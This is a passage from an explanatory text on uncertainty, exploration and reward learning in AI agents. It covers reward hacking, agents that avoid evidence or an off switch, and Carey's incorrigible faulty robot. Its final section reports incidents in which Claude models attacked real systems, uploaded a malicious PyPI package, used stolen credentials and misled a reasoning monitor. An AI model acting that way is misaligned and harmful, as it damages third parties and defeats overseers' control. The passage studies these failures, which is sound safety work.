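The second row matters most for an agent that acts on its uncertainty. Until it asked someone, the agent gave each career a 50% chance, so it valued the money at 5. Asking would have lowered that value to zero. The agent stayed uncertain because it expected more reward that way than from the answer it could already foresee. An uncertainty estimate can therefore look reasonable from outside even when the agent reached it by avoiding evidence.

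The experiment is tiny, and its result depends on the agent scoring its behavior by whichever reward function it ends up with. The RLHF methods described earlier score each response with the current reward model, so the policy probably has less incentive to plan how later labels will change that model. The incentive should grow if training covers long conversations in which the agent can influence a rater and then collect the reward.

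The agent in the last column is an example of a general fix. The builder chooses a default policy, here walking to the mother, and defines the correct reward function as the one the agent would have learned by following that policy. Armstrong and colleagues compare this to telling the agent to maximize the reward function that would have been written in an envelope if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write a reward function of its own, but doing so gives it no information about the one that would have been in the envelope.

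In theory this makes any reward-learning process uninfluenceable, but the agent has to estimate what would have happened under a policy it isn't following, and the builder has to define in advance what counts as asking. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so this protection conflicts with being able to correct the agent later.

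## Choosing between exploring, avoiding and asking

Whether an agent should explore, hold back or ask depends on how much harm a mistake would do, whether the agent can recover from it, and who could answer a question. An uncertainty estimate alone is therefore not enough to make the choice, even if it is accurate and nobody has manipulated it.

In the earlier bandit, arm A has an estimated average of 0.6 and the uncertain arm B has 0.5. With a thousand pulls to go, knowing B's average exactly is worth up to about 76 units of reward. Suppose the arms are two motions of a robot, and each of the first eight tries of B has a 2% chance of damaging it. If a repair takes as long as ten pulls, the robot loses about 6 units each time it is damaged, or about 1 unit on average over the eight tries, so the agent should explore. If the damage is permanent, the eight tries have a 15% chance of ending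 the robot's work. Arm A would have earned about 600 units, so the expected loss is about 90, which is more than the information can be worth. The agent should then avoid B, although it is as uncertain about B's average as before. If a technician can measure that average and make the motion safe, the agent should ask, as long as the inspection reduces reward by less than 76 units.

Exploring also requires the agent to see the true reward, so that it can correct its estimate. An agent that picks B because of an inflated estimate, and never sees the true reward, repeats the error.

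Directed exploration is harder to make safe than random exploration. A builder can estimate the danger of ε-greedy exploration by checking how much harm occasional random actions do in the environment, but an agent that seeks out every unfamiliar state will eventually visit every hazard it can reach. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) describes the usual safeguards. Constrained methods limit the total harm an agent may do, and shields monitor the agent and block unsafe actions. Both let the agent explore within limits, but the builder has to know what to forbid, and neither helps if the reward itself is wrong.

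### How optimization finds a reward model's errors

Reward hacking means getting a high score from a reward model without doing what the score was supposed to measure. Singha gives the example of a cleaning robot that hides trash because its reward depends on visible cleanliness. Searching hard for high scores is enough to cause this, even if the agent doesn't intend it, because the highest scores disproportionately include large positive errors.

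Suppose 99% of a language model's responses are ordinary, with a true quality of 0.5 and reward model errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The other 1% are odd, with a true quality of 0. The reward model was trained on few responses like these, so its errors on them have a standard deviation of 1. An agent that picks the highest-scoring of four responses picks an odd one about 1% of the time. With the same reward model, an agent that picks the highest-scoring of 512 picks an odd one about two-thirds of the time, because about five of the 512 are odd and the reward model often overestimates one of those by enough to score it highest.

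The table shows what happens with 512 responses if the agent adjusts each score by its uncertainty:

| Adjustment to the score | Chance of picking an odd response |
|---|---|
| Bonus of one standard deviation | 94% |
| None | 66% |
| Penalty of one standard deviation | 20% |
| Penalty of two standard deviations | 2% |

The bonus makes sense if a rater is about to label the response, since the label will correct the score. If the response goes straight to a user, the agent should apply the penalty.

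Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, built such a penalty and describe it as the reverse of curiosity. A small network learns to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses. Its prediction error α on a new response measures how unfamiliar that response is, and the response's score becomes

r̂ − λα

where r̂ is the reward model's score and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This is random network distillation with the sign reversed, except that the network copies the reward model's features instead of those of a random network.

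They had a Llama model with three billion parameters write up to 512 answers to each problem and trained the small network only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each cell gives the best accuracy at any number of answers, followed by the accuracy at 512:

| Problems | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
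| MATH-500, harder mathematics | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard, mixed reasoning | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the damage from the larger search. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. But on the two harder datasets, the agent did best when it ignored the reward model and picked the most typical answer. So the penalty helped there mainly because the reward model was so bad. Preferring typical answers would work poorly if the best answer were unusual.

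Accuracy depended heavily on the choice of features. With a random network as the target, it never rose above 74.9% at 512 answers, compared with 81.0% for the reward model's features. A larger predictor copied the features more closely but did slightly worse, because it also copied them well on unfamiliar responses.

### Penalties during training

Training a policy is an even stronger search for high scores than choosing among 512 answers, because every update moves the policy towards them. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) argues for reward models that predict a distribution of rewards, because an ordinary reward model outputs one number and gives no principled measure of uncertainty.

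Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, trained a model of this kind. It predicts an average μ and a standard deviation σ for each response, and it learns both from ordinary preference labels. The uncertainty u of a response is the average overlap between its reward distribution and those of many other responses. For two responses, the overlap is

√(2σ₁σ₂/(σ₁² + σ₂²)) × exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)²/(4(σ₁² + σ₂²)))

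When both standard deviations are 1, the overlap is 1 if the averages are equal, 0.61 if they are 2 apart and 0.01 if they are 6 apart. The policy then trains on μ − λu.

To detect reward hacking, Sun and colleagues trained a separate reward model on the other half of the preference data and treated its scores as the true reward. With an ordinary reward model, the true reward began to collapse after about 1,500 training steps. An ensemble of five ordinary models delayed this only slightly. With the new model, the true reward peaked higher and did not begin to collapse until about 3,000 steps, so the penalty delayed the policy's exploitation of the model but did not prevent it.

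This uncertainty is partly epistemic and partly aleatoric. It rose by 48% to 110% on unfamiliar material such as legal questions and Japanese text, as epistemic uncertainty should. It also rose as Sun and colleagues reversed more of the training labels, up to half of them, which adds aleatoric uncertainty. The mixture is acceptable in a penalty, since either kind is a reason to distrust a score, but an exploration bonus based on it would keep sending the agent back to questions on which raters disagree.

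The overlap formula's penalty could also miss some of the most extreme errors. A response whose average is far too high overlaps with almost nothing, so it gets a small penalty unless its σ is also large.

In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) measured how much reward models differ by chance. They trained ten identical models on the same data with the same settings, and the models gave widely varying scores to the same correct answer about who created Superman. Their method penalizes the policy more for moving away from its starting behavior where the scores have high variance.

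In a simulated bandit with three arms, the worst arm had the most uncertain estimate. An ordinary policy, based on the estimates alone, did worse than random choice 39% of the time. A cautious policy that also took the variances into account did so 0.15% of the time. Banerjee and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the cautious policy is never more likely than the ordinary one to fall below the starting policy. They acknowledge that the ordinary policy may earn more reward when the estimates are good.

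Singha's method divides an action's estimated value by a factor that grows with uncertainty:

score = μ / (1 + λ(ασ_m + βσ_h))

Here μ is the average value across five estimators, σ_m is their disagreement, σ_h is the disagreement among three simulated annotators, and α and β weight the two disagreements. With μ = 4, λ = 2, both weights at 0.5 and both disagreements at 1, the score is 4/3. When μ is negative, uncertainty raises the score instead of lowering it. The same uncertainty turns −4 into −4/3, which makes a bad action look better.

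Singha tested it in grid worlds with trap cells that gave a high observed reward but were bad for the true goal. On a 10-by-10 grid, trap visits fell by 93.6%, from about 4,290 to 274, and the average observed reward fell from 165.87 to 1.23. Some of that drop in reward is intended, because the agent was avoiding traps with high observed rewards, but the drop doesn't show that the agent did anything useful instead. On a smaller grid, the true return improved from −19.8 to −4.0. Singha reports a gap of 3.2 between observed and true return for this agent, but the two averages, 9.1 and −4.0, differ by 13.1.

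In Singha's study, agents that estimated both kinds of uncertainty but didn't use them in their choices still hit the trap 13.5 times, compared with 16.2 for an ordinary agent. Acting on ensemble disagreement alone reduced this to 4, and acting on both kinds reduced it to about zero. But Singha designed the simulated annotators to disagree about the traps, so their disagreement marked exactly the cells the agent had to avoid. Real annotators might all like a trap, in which case their disagreement wouldn't mark it.

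### Errors the whole ensemble shares

A penalty based on disagreement fails when the ensemble's members make the same mistake. Singha calls this spurious agreement. Suppose every member's error has a variance of 1 and the errors of any two members have a correlation of ρ. The disagreement within the ensemble then has a variance of 1 − ρ on average, while the average prediction of M members has an error variance of

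ρ + (1 − ρ)/M

If five ensemble members have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, their predictions also have a standard deviation of 1, and their average is typically off by 0.45. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the disagreement the agent sees falls to 0.45, while the error of the average roughly doubles to 0.92. Using 100 members instead of five reduces that error only to 0.90.

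Ensemble members are likely to share errors because they usually learn from the same labels. If raters tend to prefer long answers, every member learns to score them higher, and more data makes the members more confident in those scores. Frozen random networks don't help, because they create disagreement where data is missing, and here the data is plentiful but misleading. Banerjee and colleagues exclude this problem by assuming that errors are independent between responses and zero on average.

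The small benefit that Sun and colleagues got from their ensemble of five is consistent with this objection, though five ordinary members might also have been too few or too similar. Either way, a builder needs evidence beyond the members' agreement to tell whether they are right.

### What a question is worth

A person can supply that evidence. The agent can ask raters to compare responses during training, and it can ask permission before it acts. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes the decision to ask permission in the case of a robot that is trying to benefit a person but doesn't know exactly what the person wants.

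The robot is considering an act with an unknown value U to the person. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the act and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. A person who judges correctly allows the act only if U is positive, so the gain from asking is

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

where E means the average over the robot's beliefs about U. The gain can't be negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks U could be either above or below zero. The robot therefore has no incentive to disable its off switch. If the robot instead treats a shutdown as a random event, like a lightning strike, the incentive to wait disappears.

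Suppose the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1. If it acts without asking, it gets 0.5 on average. The act does harm 31% of the time, by 0.64 on average. Asking first avoids that harm, so the expected gain from asking is 0.31 × 0.64, or about 0.198. If a question takes time worth 0.05 to the person, the robot should ask, for a net gain of 0.148.

Now suppose the correct standard deviation is 1 but the robot believes something else:

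| Standard deviation the robot believes | Gain it expects from asking | Asks at a cost of 0.05 | Asks at a cost of 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Almost 0 | No | No |
| 0.5 | 0.042 | No | No |
| 1 (correct) | 0.198 | Yes | No |
| 2 | 0.573 | Yes | Yes |

With a standard deviation of 0.1, the robot estimates the chance of harm at about one in 3.5 million. It therefore expects no gain from asking, and won't ask even at a penalty of 0.05. Halving the correct standard deviation is enough to stop it from asking at that penalty. Doubling the correct standard deviation makes it accept a penalty of 0.30 for an answer worth 0.198. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also conclude that an overconfident agent is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective. In their simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the true posterior, and excess uncertainty did more damage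 when the robot had more actions to choose from.

The person's judgment matters as much as the robot's uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. For a robot with a bell-shaped belief, they derive the gain from asking a fallible person:

gain = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the belief, π(U) is the probability that the person allows an act of value U, and π′ is the slope of π. C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large if the person's decisions depend strongly on U, and the second is what the robot would lose if the person overruled it at random. For a perfect judge in the example, the terms are 0.352 and 0.154, and their difference is again 0.198.

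In a simpler model where the person gives the wrong answer with a fixed probability q, the gain from asking is 0.198 − 0.896q. Asking stops being worthwhile when the person is wrong more than 22% of the time, or 16.5% if each question reduces the gain by 0.05. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a robot has less reason to accept shutdown if it is certain of what a person wants and knows the person is irrational.

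The game covers a single decision in which the person is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its off switch, consult those sources and then decide for itself.

### Uncertainty about the wrong thing

The argument for asking depends on the robot's beliefs being roughly right. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what happens when they aren't. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is the general framework behind the off-switch game.

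In Carey's example, an unknown number θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the person knows which. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, so it gives either 2 or −50, and a safe action is worth 1. In 10% of cases, a programming error flips a sign, and the robot believes the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ. The robot is still uncertain about θ, as recommended in work on the off-switch game, but it now expects the risky action to give either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so the person's instructions can't change its choice.

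In 5% of cases, the robot has the faulty formula, θ is 1, and the robot loses 50. Averaged over all cases, that is a loss of 2.5, more than the robot can gain in the other cases. Adding an off switch doesn't help if the robot decides for itself whether to obey, because its faulty formula makes continuing look better than shutting down whether θ is 0 or 1.

Hard-coding obedience restores a positive average. The person can order the safe action and then shutdown, which yields 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9. But the faulty robot will take a route that avoids the off switch if it can. A large reward for shutting down makes even the working robot shut down. A reward equal to what the robot would otherwise have earned leaves it indifferent to shutdown, so a tiny benefit from avoiding the switch is enough to make it do so.

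Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism should depend on as little as possible, such as one small verified module, and not on the whole prior and reward function being correct. This is convincing for emergencies, since people most need an off switch when the rest of the design has failed. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) similarly treats shutdown as an emergency stop whose value doesn't depend on the robot's task. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' argument remains useful for ordinary decisions, where the agent's model is roughly right and it must decide whether to interrupt someone.

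An agent can also explore well without discovering that its goal is wrong. Suppose training rewarded an agent for reaching the exit of a maze, and a green arrow always marked the exit. The agent may have learned to look for green arrows. In a larger maze where the arrow and the exit are in different places, exploring helps it find the arrow, but that goal gives it no reason to find out whether people wanted the arrow or the exit. Better exploration then makes it more effective at pursuing the wrong goal. An agent that people could easily correct would look for information about the goal itself.

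This worry applies mainly to exploration within an episode, which the trained policy controls. Between episodes, an algorithm written by the builder directs exploration, for example through reward noise or a novelty bonus, and the agent doesn't weigh what the information is worth to it. Even within an episode, a policy that was uncertain about its goal would value information about that goal, just as the robot in the off-switch game values the person's answer. This is a good reply in principle, but it requires the builder to give the agent a set of possible goals that includes the right one, and Carey's faulty robot had no such set.

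### Whether language model agents know when to ask

A language model agent that carries out long tasks faces the same choice repeatedly. It can ask at the right moments only if it can tell the tasks it will fail from the ones it will complete. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* (2026) separates this ability, which it calls discrimination, from calibration. Across 24 months of model development, calibration improved noticeably in recent leading models, while discrimination improved on some benchmarks but stagnated or got worse on others.

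Calibration alone doesn't let an agent choose which tasks to ask about. Suppose an agent completes 70 of 100 tasks and reports 70% confidence in every one. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which 30 tasks it will fail, so a person would have to check about 90 tasks to catch 27 of the failures. An agent with perfect discrimination, meaning its confidence was always lower on the tasks it would fail, could catch the same number with 27 questions. Researchers at Princeton University conclude that moderate reliability may be enough where people review the output, as with coding assistants, but not where the agent works alone.

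Training can make a model's confidence match its accuracy more closely, though perhaps not where an agent most needs it. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026) asked ten small open models to estimate their chance of answering multiple-choice questions correctly. These estimates had a correlation of only 0.04 with the models' actual accuracy. The researchers then trained each model, with a small added output, to predict its own accuracy, and the correlation rose to 0.73 on topics left out of training.

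The models had learned two signals. Their confidence followed accuracy on questions close to the training data, but on more distant questions it followed consistency, meaning how strongly the model favored a single answer. For M possible answers, Yax and colleagues define consistency as 1 − H/log M, where H is the entropy of the model's answer probabilities. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer a probability of 97% and each of three others, including the right one, 1%. Its consistency is 0.88, and its accuracy is 0.01. If its confidence followed consistency, it would be high on this kind of error, which is when the model most needs to ask a question.

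For one model trained on medical questions, confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. Its confidence never fell below 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing, although its actual accuracy did on many questions because it kept choosing the same wrong answer. On arithmetic, where the test topics resembled the training topics, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.99. The models were small and answered without reasoning first, so these results may not apply to leading models. But asking the same model repeatedly doesn't reveal an error it makes every time, just as comparing an ensemble's members doesn't reveal an error they all share.

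The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes monitoring from control and notes that a model may represent how good its answer is without reliably acting on that information. Builders should therefore test both whether the agent's confidence is accurate and whether the agent stops or asks when its confidence is low.

### When an agent discounts the evidence

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

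The models went wrong in what they believed about their surroundings and how they acted on that belief, not because learned noise or an exploration bonus sent them there. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, despite clear evidence that they were real. When Anthropic showed the outputs one at a time to fresh copies of the model, without the earlier history, the copies were much more likely to recognize a real system. The model could therefore read the evidence, but had discounted it during the task.

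A mistaken belief that the targets were simulated only partly explains why the models attacked real ones. In July, Anthropic reported that this belief was apparently the reason, but it now says it should not have made such a strong claim based on what the models said they believed. When its researchers edited the record to make it more obvious that the internet was real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic names two problems, biased reasoning and recklessness, where recklessness means a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

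By a rough calculation, even a small doubt that the surroundings were simulated should have been enough reason to stop. Suppose continuing is worth 1 if the surroundings are simulated and does damage worth 100 if they are real. Continuing is then worthwhile only if the chance that they are real is below 1 in 101. An agent would have to be about 99% sure that they are simulated, and much of the evidence suggested they were real.

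In the other incidents, the models went wrong at different points. An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a full replica. It stopped its attack once it recognized the mistake, though it continued in most of Anthropic's reruns. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognized that a company was real but assumed it was a permitted target. Clues that nobody had authorized the attack made the model much less likely to proceed, so asking about permission might have prevented the harm.

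In a simulated version of the PyPI incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 still did so in about 30%. Every time they did, they had first stated that the environment was simulated. That was true, so the rate in a real environment could be different.

To check an agent's confidence, a builder should give the checker the evidence without the agent's account of it. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the PyPI incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. The fresh copies, which saw only the outputs, were harder to mislead. The agent also needs a working way to stop. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.
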